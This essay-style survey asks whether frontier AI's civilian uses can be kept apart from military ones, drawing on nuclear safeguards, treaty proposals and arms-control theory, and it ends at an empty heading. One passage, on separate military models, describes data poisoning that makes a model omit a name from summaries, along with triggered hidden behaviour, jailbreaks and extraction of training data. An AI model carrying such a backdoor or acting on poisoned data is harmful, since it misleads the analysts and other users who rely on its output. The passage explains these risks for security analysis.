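# Whether civilian AI benefits can be institutionally separated from military use

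## What it means to separate civilian from military use

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Examples include nuclear reactors, industrial chemicals, microbiology, rockets and artificial intelligence (AI). Since the Second World War, governments have tried several times to share the civilian benefits of such technologies while keeping them out of weapons. They have sent inspectors into nuclear plants, signed treaties on the purposes of biological work and founded laboratories that refuse military projects. The companies that build the most capable AI models now attempt something similar through published rules on what customers may do and clauses in their government contracts.

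Separation here means any rule, institution or technical control that keeps civilian use of a technology apart from military use. It can be partial. A country may bar its army from one application but allow others, or run a strictly civilian laboratory whose findings any army can read.

Suppose a company trains an AI model that is good at summarising documents. A hospital uses it to condense patient records, so that a doctor on the night shift can see in a minute what happened to someone over ten days. An army's intelligence unit uses the same model to condense intercepted messages, so that an analyst can see who has been talking to whom. Both customers want a short, accurate account of a long text, and neither is building a weapon, but a commander may use the analyst's summary to decide whom to strike.

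### Two meanings of "dual use"

The term "dual-use" comes from arms control. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, found no use of it earlier than 1993, in a discussion of products that have ordinary uses but can also go into weapons of mass destruction. The idea is much older, since medieval archers hunted with the same weapon they took to war. Technology also moves from military to civilian use. The microwave oven, for example, was developed from a component of wartime radar.

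Export law has made "dual use" a legal category. EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of law, summarises the European Union's 2021 regulation as applying the term to goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines the term more broadly, counting terrorism among the possible second uses.

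Biologists usually use "dual use" to describe research that could bring benefit or harm, rather than technology with both civilian and military uses. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American offices in 2001, people in the life sciences worried less about armies borrowing civilian tools than about anyone misusing them. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) uses both meanings in a single chapter: the arms-control sense, and a "dual use dilemma" in which the techniques that improve human life also serve bioterrorists. Attention shifted at the same time from equipment and materials to research itself, a change that *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, traces to the same report. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still uses the benefit-harm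 sense, covering research that anyone could turn to beneficial or harmful ends.

The two senses overlap, but a use can easily fit one and not the other. A gang that steals patient records and has an AI model summarise them to find people to blackmail does harm with no military involvement. Conversely, a brain scanner designed to assess blast injuries in service personnel, an example Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention, is plainly a military application, but they doubt that even scientists who oppose military research would want to deny it to the injured. The benefit-harm sense is also broad enough to include a kitchen knife, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) point out in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They suggest reserving the label for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

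The confusion has affected AI policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the term "dual-use foundation model" for systems that might, for instance, help an amateur make a biological weapon. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) objected that this focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had crowded out attention to armed forces' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. A policy can be strict about bioterrorism without covering the unit with the intercepted messages, whose use of AI is what civil-military separation concerns.

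### Three methods

One method is to control the item. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep accounts of the nuclear material a state has declared, and check them with seals, cameras and visits. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to detect diversion, the transfer of something from a declared civilian use to a military one. The method suits uranium, which inspectors can weigh and locate. It is less clear what they would measure for the summarising model. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI systems contain no distinctive hardware or software that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing, and that training data is what distinguishes one system from another.

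Another way to separate the two uses is to control the purpose, by treaty or charter. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as quoted in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, a United Nations disarmament page. This kind of rule is called a general purpose criterion. It doesn't list forbidden organisms, so the same vial can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons plant, and the rule still applies when someone engineers a new germ. But somebody has to judge intentions, and the National Research Council thought useful distinctions of this kind were hard to draw at the level of basic research.

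Suppliers can also control the user, usually by contract. An AI company's usage policy, its published rules on what its models may do for customers, might permit the hospital's summaries and forbid the intelligence unit's. The company needs no treaty and can change the policy in an afternoon, but the policy binds only people who get the model on the company's terms.

Existing systems combine these methods. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* begins with five facts that an American exporter must establish: what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The EU regulation controls a long list of items, from nuclear materials to avionics, but it also covers unlisted goods when the buyer intends them for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An unlisted document summariser could therefore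 need a licence because of its buyer and intended use.

Export controls are a limited precedent, though, because they govern what crosses a border. Licensing officers can use them to keep a technology from a foreign army, but not to restrict how the exporter's own government uses it at home. Much of the present argument over AI is about that domestic use.

### Three things to keep apart

People who disagree about whether separation is possible are often thinking of separating different things. The most ambitious form of separation covers a whole technology. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, each state without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, which the IAEA says are meant to provide credible assurance that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The equivalent for AI would keep frontier models out of armed forces altogether, barring their use for payroll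 as well as for intelligence summaries.

A narrower kind of separation bars some military uses and allows others. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the United States stopped its offensive work but kept its military research on immunisation and safety. A similar rule for AI might let soldiers use a model to summarise supply reports but not to draw up target lists. Someone would then have to decide whether the rule allows summaries of intercepted messages, which could be used for a target list the next day.

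Finally, an institution can be kept separate from military work. CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), provides that the particle physics laboratory near Geneva shall have "no concern with work for military requirements". Many German universities have made similar commitments, known as civil clauses, which Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, trace back to the founding of the Technical University of Berlin in 1946. CERN's rule is stricter about armies than the Biological Weapons Convention, under which a defence ministry may grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine. States have long disagreed over whether "peaceful" means non-military, as in CERN's rule, or only non-aggressive, as in the Biological Weapons Convention. CERN's rule is looser in another respect,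 because the same article requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available, so armed forces can use its physics even though the laboratory does not work for them.

That gap between institution and technology also matters for AI. The hospital in the example is entirely civilian, but we can't infer from this who else runs the model.

Separating institutions is also different from separating uses. Suppose the army's own hospital adopts the summariser for wounded soldiers. A ban on military customers would prevent this, but a ban on intelligence work would not. A private firm that summarises intercepts for the army, meanwhile, is formally a civilian customer. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens cite soldiers' use of personal smartphones on duty as a reason to doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the uses of a technology once it is everywhere.

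### Why one model serves many customers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are language models, which take in text (and often images or sound) and respond with text. Developers first run an enormous body of writing through the model and adjust its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until it predicts the next piece of text well. They then train it further on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions. The result is a file containing the final parameters, called the model's weights.

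Everything a model does for a customer comes from running its file of weights on new input. A hospital might supply patient records and an intelligence unit might supply intercepts, both asking for a summary, and the same weights can process both requests. Grinbaum and Adomaitis call language models a "generalist technology" because the same system produces useful output across a wide range of settings. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel needs at least some reconfiguring before it can make bomb material efficiently, whereas a summariser can be switched from medical to intelligence work by giving it a different document.

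Developers also have a financial incentive to sell one model as widely as possible. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and the developer pays for it before the first sale. Each additional customer then costs little more than the computing time to handle its requests.

Customers can still adapt a model. The simplest way is to write standing instructions, such as a note that all documents will be in military shorthand. A more thorough way is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the customer's own material and changes its weights. Khlaaf and colleagues reported in 2024 that commercial AI laboratories were already working with armed forces to fine-tune their models on military data. They attribute this to neural networks' poor performance on tasks unlike anything in their training data. Fine-tuning makes separation slightly easier in one respect, because it creates a second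 file and a rule can name the army's version. But both versions come from the same original training run, which hospitals and other civilian customers helped to pay for.

### How a model reaches an army

The simplest route is a direct contract, in which a defence ministry buys access from the developer and the developer knows who its customer is. The terms they negotiate may keep the developer's usage policy, add exceptions to it, or replace it with an "any lawful use" clause that lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows.

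Cloud providers rent out computing power and software, and many also offer AI models from other firms, which places them between the developer and the user. The intelligence unit might get the summariser through an account its ministry already holds for storage and email. The unit's agreement would then be with the cloud provider, and the developer's restrictions would reach the unit only if the provider passed them on.

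An integrator is a contractor, such as Palantir, that builds someone else's model into a larger military system. An analyst who sees a "summarise" button in a case file may not know whose model it uses. Khlaaf and colleagues, describing the market for such products, report that Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised a platform that would automatically generate targeting reports from publicly available information, and that Scale AI, a data company, pitched a system to US Special Operations Command for use across the defence department's AI programmes.

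Some of these arrangements put the model on a classified network, which a government keeps apart from the public internet for secret material. Intercepted messages would normally stay on such a network, so the developer or its partner has to install a copy of the model there. Most of the developer's staff then have no ordinary way to see what users ask it. The hospital's copy, by contrast, may run on a commercial service that the developer monitors every day.

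The last route needs no supplier. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The intelligence unit can run such a model on its own machines. It may have accepted a licence with conditions, but the developer need never know that the unit is using the model. American export rules offer little help, since BIS's steps place most publicly available software outside the regulations, with exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make firearms. Developers that keep their weights private face a similar problem. Khlaaf and colleagues point to model extraction, in which an outsider collects a model's answers and trains a second model to imitate it.

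These routes can be combined. For example, an integrator may rent the model from a cloud provider and install the finished product on a classified network. Three companies and a ministry then each handle part of the arrangement, and perhaps none of them sees all of it.

### The question

Separating civilian from military use means that governments and suppliers give hospitals, schools and firms the benefits of frontier AI models while keeping the same models out of military use, either entirely or for a stated class of uses, such as intelligence and targeting. If this is possible, we also need to know which method would achieve it (counting items, limiting purposes or restricting users), which of the routes above it would cover, and how likely someone outside the army would be to notice a breach. Any answer should specify whether it is about a civilian institution or the technology the institution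 relies on, because the institution may be easy to protect even when the technology is not.

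## The case for separation: inspected treaties and separate models

People who think governments can keep civilian and military AI apart have two different arrangements in mind. One is a treaty, modeled on nuclear agreements, that gives countries access to AI if they promise to use it peacefully and let inspectors check. The other lets armed forces use AI, provided they stop building on the commercial models that hospitals and firms use.

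### Atoms for Peace

The treaty idea goes back to US President Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), an address to the United Nations General Assembly. He said that the United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its monopoly was over, because Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union now had the knowledge too. He expected that knowledge to spread further, possibly to every country. So he proposed that the leading nuclear powers each give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to farming, medicine and electricity for regions short of power.

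The speech did not ask countries to accept limits on weapons work in return for reactors and know-how, although later writers usually describe it as that bargain. Eisenhower saw an advantage in starting the fuel bank without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that any attempt at worldwide inspection would cause. The pledge to accept limits and the inspectors came with the Statute of the IAEA, which countries could sign from October 1956.

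Article II of the Statute requires the agency to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy around the world to improve health and prosperity. The agency must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose.

Later articles set out a procedure for these tasks. Suppose a government wants a research reactor to make isotopes for its hospitals. It explains the project to the agency, which may send someone to examine it. The agency's Board of Governors then considers, among other things, whether the project is feasible and whether the country could manage without help. If the Board approves, the government signs an agreement not to use the help for any military purpose and to accept safeguards. Inspectors then have access at all times to the relevant places, records and staff. If they find a breach, the Board tells the government to correct it and reports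 the matter to the UN Security Council. If the government still does nothing, the Board can withdraw the help and ask for the material back.

The pledge in these agreements covers only what the agency supplied, so a country with its own weapons programme could accept the hospital reactor and keep the programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later required much more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites Klein and Patrick's summary of the treaty's terms, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear-armed states promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful technology with recipients that complied with safeguards.

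Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, ask what AI policy can learn from an agency that both promotes and controls a technology. Combining the two jobs gives countries that want reactors a reason to admit inspectors, and suppliers who trust the inspectors have less reason to withhold them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, found the same incentive in the chemical weapons regime, whose members receive support for peaceful chemistry. They studied five security agreements and concluded that verification was essential, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme.

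### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. He made the comparison again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026).

Researchers have been more cautious than Altman. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on topics including the first years after the discovery of fission, great-power rivalry, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz finds that these works often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI to resemble uranium. They borrow the vocabulary of deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or cite the ambitious proposals of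 the 1940s to argue that equally ambitious ones for AI deserve consideration. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress the model's limits. Hatz reads Law and Ho, among others, as thinking it inappropriate to copy any single institution. The number of papers that mention the IAEA is therefore a poor measure of support for an AI equivalent.

Hatz describes one version of the bargain, O'Keefe's 2024 plan "Chips for Peace", which O'Keefe modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

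Belfield (2025) works out the mechanism in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would require developers to give notice before any very large training run, with the threshold currently at about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They would also require a risk assessment, an audit of the data centre and tests of the finished model. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules, check that countries followed them, and promote access to AI through training, computing infrastructure and joint public projects. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country whose rules the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced AI chips.

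Chips take the place of uranium in this scheme because they are scarce, physical and hard to make. Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. The data centres are also hard to hide. On the trends he cites, a 2030 training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's and draw about as much power as a city of a million people.

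*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead to certify countries and leave firms to their national regulators. An International AI Organization, modeled on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, would check whether a country's AI rules meet an agreed minimum and whether the country enforces them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

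The organisation could make these trade bans a condition of certification. States normally struggle to punish an offender together because each hopes the others will bear the cost. With this condition, a state that kept trading with the offender would risk losing its own certificate, so states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues also want the organisation, or a related body, to share safe AI technology with poorer countries.

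More recent proposals follow similar lines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Robinson called in 2025 for a "Grand Bargain" on AI, with immediate US-China talks and a first version of an international agency by 2028. The paper's own proposal is an enforcement ladder that copies the IAEA's. Serious violations would go to a multilateral body, and participating states could respond with export controls or by cutting the offender off from shared computing power. Cutting off computing power is the closest equivalent in the AI proposals to the Statute's power to stop help and recall material.

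### What happened to "any military purpose"

None of these designs does quite what the Statute did. Belfield's version of Article II keeps the first task almost word for word, with "frontier AI models" in place of atomic energy. In the second task, it replaces the ban on military purposes with a duty to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in "an unsafe or insecure manner". An intelligence unit could therefore summarise intercepts with a thoroughly tested model on a well-guarded network without breaking the rules.

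Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, which they define as all AI except what is "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Elsewhere they say that the distinction depends on the context in which the technology is used. These two tests classify the document summariser differently. A company built it, so under the first test it is civilian even when the intelligence unit runs it. Under the second, the unit's use is military, and the organisation has no authority over it.

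They started with civilian AI because private firms were producing most of the leading models, and because international regulation already worked in several civilian industries while arms control was slow and often failed. They also expected the civilian rules to serve as a test for military ones and, in the meantime, to make military AI somewhat safer, since most military technology relies on civilian supply chains. This last point is a good argument for regulating civilian AI, but it depends on armies and hospitals using the same technology. Certification of this kind would give civilian and military AI separate rules but would not stop a model from moving between civilian and military use.

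An agency could restore the missing clause, for example by offering a poorer country's hospitals free use of a frontier model on the agency's own computers in return for a signed promise not to use it for military purposes. If the country broke the promise, the agency could close the account. This would resemble the original Statute more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the promise would cover only the agency's help, and the country could still buy or build a different model for its army. Such a narrow promise would be easier to ask for but would do less to limit military use.

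### Is there anything to inspect?

An inspected treaty needs a line between civilian and military use that both sides can recognise. For nuclear technology, enrichment provides much of that line, because an inspector can measure whether uranium suits a power station or a bomb. Hatz, in a series of blog posts she co-wrote on Atoms for Peace, points out that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) goes further, arguing that checks like the IAEA's would not work on AI because it is software with uses throughout society, which makes it "the very opposite of nuclear weapons". If that is right, nobody could verify that a government that signs the pledge has given anything up.

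Belfield and Baker both defend the analogy. Belfield agrees that a finished model is intangible but argues that training one is a physical process that needs expensive machines and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could monitor it much as they monitor a centrifuge plant. Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz reviews, thought verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

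This supports inspecting training but does little for separation, because the training run that produces a summariser for hospitals also produces one for the intelligence unit. An auditor in the data centre could confirm that the developer had given notice, assessed the risks and secured the building without learning anything about who would use the model.

Röhrlich disputes that nuclear technology ever had the hard line that critics find lacking in AI. Most proliferation crises, she writes, centered on disagreement about where the line lay, and the thresholds came out of long political, legal and technical negotiation. States adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. On this view, the lack of an agreed line for AI in the 2020s is roughly what one would expect this early. But the nuclear history doesn't show that a line for AI can be negotiated.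 Nuclear negotiators argued about how to treat materials and plants that inspectors could find and measure, and a treaty on military use of AI would need something inspectors could check in the same way.

Hatz and her co-author suggest drawing the line at dangerous capabilities. Under their "if-then commitments", developers could carry on unless a test showed that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, which would trigger restrictions. A tester can check a model for such a capability without knowing who the customer is. But this line separates benefit from harm, as biologists use the term "dual use", rather than civilian from military use. A military task such as summarising intercepted messages would probably never trigger the restrictions.

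*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the international proposals, including Belfield's, depend on technical mechanisms that don't yet exist in a form governments can rely on. Chips would have to meter their own use, and developers would have to prove cryptographically that a training run had followed the rules without revealing their secrets.

The bargain also needs someone able to offer it. Under Eisenhower, the United States used its large lead in nuclear technology to set terms. Hatz and her co-author doubt that a leading country or company could do this in AI, where intense competition rewards speed, and they warn that restricting chips could deepen the divisions between rival blocs. That worry has a precedent in the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of the 1940s to give an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work, which the Soviet Union rejected.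 Boudreaux and colleagues, in another work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

American policy in early 2026 offered other countries the benefits of AI without the conditions an inspected treaty would impose. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that American officials at the New Delhi summit promoted exports of the country's chips, cloud services and models, while Washington opposed formal structures for governing AI worldwide. A country that can buy the chips without a treaty has little reason to let inspectors in.

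Belfield answers such doubts by proposing to start small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but the agency now has 178 members and much more intrusive inspections. He expects tests of new models to build agreement about the risks as evidence accumulates. Röhrlich adds that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority, and that several people involved in the early nuclear age doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading. Both points are good reasons not to treat one year's politics as final. However, Belfield's gradual route leads to a safety regime, and someone would still have to restore the military clause.

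### Separate models for armed forces

Khlaaf and colleagues argue on national security grounds that it may be necessary to insulate both military AI systems and personal data from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms build on. One barrier would keep personal data out of these models, and another would keep the models out of military systems. The proposal would not keep AI out of armies altogether. The argument has three premises.

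The first is that personal data in commercial models feeds surveillance and targeting. Developers train their models on material scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, including a great deal about private people. An army can use this information to find people, much as advertisers use it to find customers. Khlaaf and colleagues point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that relied on personal information and that the Israeli military used in Gaza. They say the systems facilitated a significant civilian death toll. None was a foundation model, so the systems are evidence of what personal data can do in targeting, but only a precedent for what commercial models might do.

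The danger also runs in the other direction, since any foreign army can use a commercial model trained on the personal data of another country's citizens. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection because attackers have extracted training data from models just by asking them questions. Removing a person's data after training is also unreliable. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which an attempt to make a model "unlearn" someone's data allowed an attacker to reconstruct it. They conclude that developers should leave personal data out from the start, and that legal restrictions on selling such data should extend to models trained on it. A 2024 American order on sales of bulk personal data to hostile countries did not cover those models.

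The second premise is that using a commercial model gives an army's enemies new ways to attack it. Suppose a hostile intelligence service plants text on thousands of web pages, knowing that a developer will collect them for training. The text teaches the model to leave a certain name out of any summary. A hospital using the model would probably never notice, but an intelligence unit running the same weights would lose track of someone it was looking for. Khlaaf and colleagues describe several similar attacks, including poisoned web data and hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, as well as "jailbreaks", inputs crafted to defeat a model's restrictions. They don't consider fine-tuning on military data a dependable fix, because attackers may be able to bypass whatever it adds.

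The third is that nobody can trace how a commercial model was made. Buyers of military and safety-critical systems normally require a record of every component and development step, so that they can check for tampering. Commercial models have no complete record of their data or of the many people who labelled examples and scored answers, any of whom could have introduced a flaw, deliberately or not.

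The premises about attacks and traceability support the barrier around military systems fairly directly, but the premise about personal data has a gap. As evidence of the danger, Khlaaf and colleagues cite a case in which someone used a commercial face recognition service to find web pages about a stranger, and a foundation model then inferred the person's name and job from those pages. Because the model was given the pages, the result would have been much the same even if developers had removed every trace of the person from its training data. The intelligence unit's summariser works the same way, since the personal information it needs is in the intercepted messages. Removing personal data from training would protect people from a model that had memorised their details, but not from someone who already has their files and gives them to a capable model.

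### What separate models would cost

Separation would require armed forces to give up the cheapest way of getting good AI. An army that buys access to a commercial model shares the cost of training with other customers, such as hospitals and banks, while an army with its own model pays the full cost, and pays again when the model falls behind. Trager and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI, against about $47 billion from American firms. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars each before long, and later tens of billions. Few defence ministries could pay that, and smaller countries would have to choose between a weak model of their own and one from an ally.

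Paying for a separate military model might not get the army what it wants. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a model built only for military use would still make the mistakes neural networks make, and that outsiders who could see its answers might still extract its data. A general could reasonably ask why the army should pay more for a system that is probably less capable and still unreliable, while its adversaries adapt the best commercial models they can get.

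Khlaaf and colleagues partly answer the objection that commercial models are cheaper. They argue that an army doesn't need a model that can do everything, because narrow models built for one military purpose perform better at that purpose. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. If a commercial model is not safe enough to deploy, its lower price doesn't matter, and the proper comparison is between a separate model and none. Khlaaf and colleagues also suggest that the added risks may outweigh any benefit AI brings to military systems.

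The security half of this answer has held up better than the half about narrow tools. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since 2024, so an army that restricted itself to narrow ones would give up more now than it would have then. A narrow tool may be enough to recognise a type of vehicle in a photograph, but summarising any message on any subject in a dozen languages is almost by definition a general task. Khlaaf and colleagues allow for this by asking governments to assess whether military-only models are possible without commercial sources and whether they would be more accurate.

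The cost of separate models depends partly on whether capability will keep depending on computing power. Belfield, who supports an inspected treaty, assumes it will, and admits that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if it did not. Khlaaf and colleagues reject this assumption, citing demonstrations that developers can make equally capable replicas of large models with far less computing power. If they are right, a defence ministry could afford its own model, but controlling chips would give inspectors much less leverage. If Belfield is right, chips are worth controlling, but few armies could pay for a separate frontier model. Even a cheap replica might fail Khlaaf and colleagues' own test, because if it learned by imitating a commercial model's answers, the army would again be relying on a system whose origins it could not trace.

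## The case that general-purpose AI cannot be separated

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet governments have managed to limit warships, missiles and chemical weapons. So having both civilian and military uses doesn't by itself make AI impossible to separate into the two. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain in *Dual Use Deception* why this overlap ruins some arms control agreements and not others. Their theory gives the best-developed reason to think it would ruin agreements on AI.

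### What inspectors need and what they learn

When two states agree to limit a weapon, each has to be able to catch the other cheating. The access this requires can also reveal the host's weaknesses to an enemy. Political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine whether states can see enough to trust an agreement without giving away too much.

One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by how much the military and civilian versions differ in physical appearance, development path and deployment, and by how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship scores high because it has heavy guns and armour, and a merchant ship makes a poor substitute. The document summariser scores low on almost every measure because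 the hospital and the intelligence unit can use the same weights. Only deployment might differ, since the unit probably keeps its copy on a classified network, but outsiders can't see into that network.

The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much sensitive information an inspection exposes. Foreign inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it isn't building armed drones may also see power systems that the firm hides from its competitors, and learn how quickly the country could produce other military drones in a war. The problem is worse with the summariser, because an inspector would have to search the computers that hold an intelligence unit's intercepts to confirm that the unit wasn't using it.

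Combining the two features gives four kinds of technology:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range rockets after 1970) | States need close inspection and can tolerate it (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | States avoid or restrict inspection and can manage without much of it (warships) | States need close inspection and refuse it (satellites after 1970) |

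Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone" for arms control.

### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, they listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. Five technologies changed character over time, so the list yields 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored both features as high or low, then used a case study to see whether detection or disclosure problems had shaped the negotiations.

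Rockets are one technology whose civilian and military versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme as for its missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on missiles in the SALT talks.

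Space weapons became harder to control as satellites took on more uses. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricted weapons in orbit without inspectors, because American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting bomb by their own means. In the 1970s satellites spread into targeting, navigation and commerce, and spacecraft became much better at manoeuvring close to one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might reveal too much about American forces and civilian space work.

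In the mixed cases, states reached agreements by working around a single problem. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped tonnage without inspectors, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. The same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but an inspector inside it learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states let inspectors in.

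By their own scoring, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. That result depends partly on judgement. Their summary table gives chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores: hard to distinguish, few military uses, many civilian ones. Yet they put chemicals in the cell where agreement is possible and biotechnology in the dead zone, which matches how the two treaties turned out. They justify the chemical placement by the weapons' narrow military role, but elsewhere they describe biological weapons in the same way. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although the table records no attempt to limit them, perhaps because nobody wanted to.

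The comparisons within a single period are more convincing. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a missile treaty, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stuck. Bad relations can't explain why the same two governments agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, though a difference in how much they valued the two kinds of weapon might.

Vaynman and Volpe deliberately set such other causes aside to isolate the effect of technology. Their theory can therefore predict which agreements will be harder, all else being equal, but not how much that difficulty matters compared with politics. It may matter less than they suggest. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, studied 128 treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and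 none in the 2000s. Missiles and tanks had not become harder to recognise, so a change in the technology probably does not explain the drop. Wan and colleagues attribute successful verification to a political condition, mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable.

### From weapons to models

AI isn't one of the 24 technologies in the data set. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, stealth and microprocessors, and they describe AI as a similar enabling technology. They say that most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone and that no agreement has ever limited them, but they concede that states had little to gain from limiting them. Their view of AI is therefore a prediction from the theory that no case in the data set tests directly.

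Vaynman and Volpe predict that any sign of an AI system's military purpose will lie deep inside its code, so checking for it will require access to the system's inner workings. Because AI will spread through both armed forces and industry, governments will fear that even limited access could teach a rival about their other weapons or products. Vaynman and Volpe expect this to block controls on military AI even if governments agree that they want them.

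*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, assesses how easily civilian and military uses of foundation models can be told apart at each stage. It rates a model's inputs as the hardest to distinguish. Data scores low, algorithms very low, and computing power low to medium, since a buyer of chips always has a plausible civilian reason. Fine-tuning data reveals more about an owner's intentions. If an inspector found that a ministry had adapted a model on satellite images of missile launchers, the purpose would be fairly clear. But an intelligence unit that uses a model to summarise documents may not need to adapt it at all.

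As a model improves, its capabilities become harder to classify. Hickey's examples include a medical model that could help with battlefield triage and a customer support model that could analyse intelligence. The narrow systems that armies used before were easier for rivals to interpret. The American Aegis missile defence system could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done badly against longer-range ones, so deploying it could signal a defence against Iran without threatening Russia. Hickey notes that Vladimir Putin supported such a deployment in 2009. A more general model might stop longer-range missiles too, in which case deploying it would no longer send that signal.

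The ratings improve at the stages of use and deployment. Hickey scored software as medium and military hardware as high, and thought deployments would be easier to tell apart if armies used specialised versions. Much would also depend on how far civilian progress carried over into military strength. In 2024 Hickey considered military use of foundation models very limited, partly because they were too unreliable. That judgement soon became outdated. Wan and colleagues describe how the Pentagon used Maven, an AI-driven intelligence platform made by Palantir, in the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026.

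### Objections to the nuclear comparison

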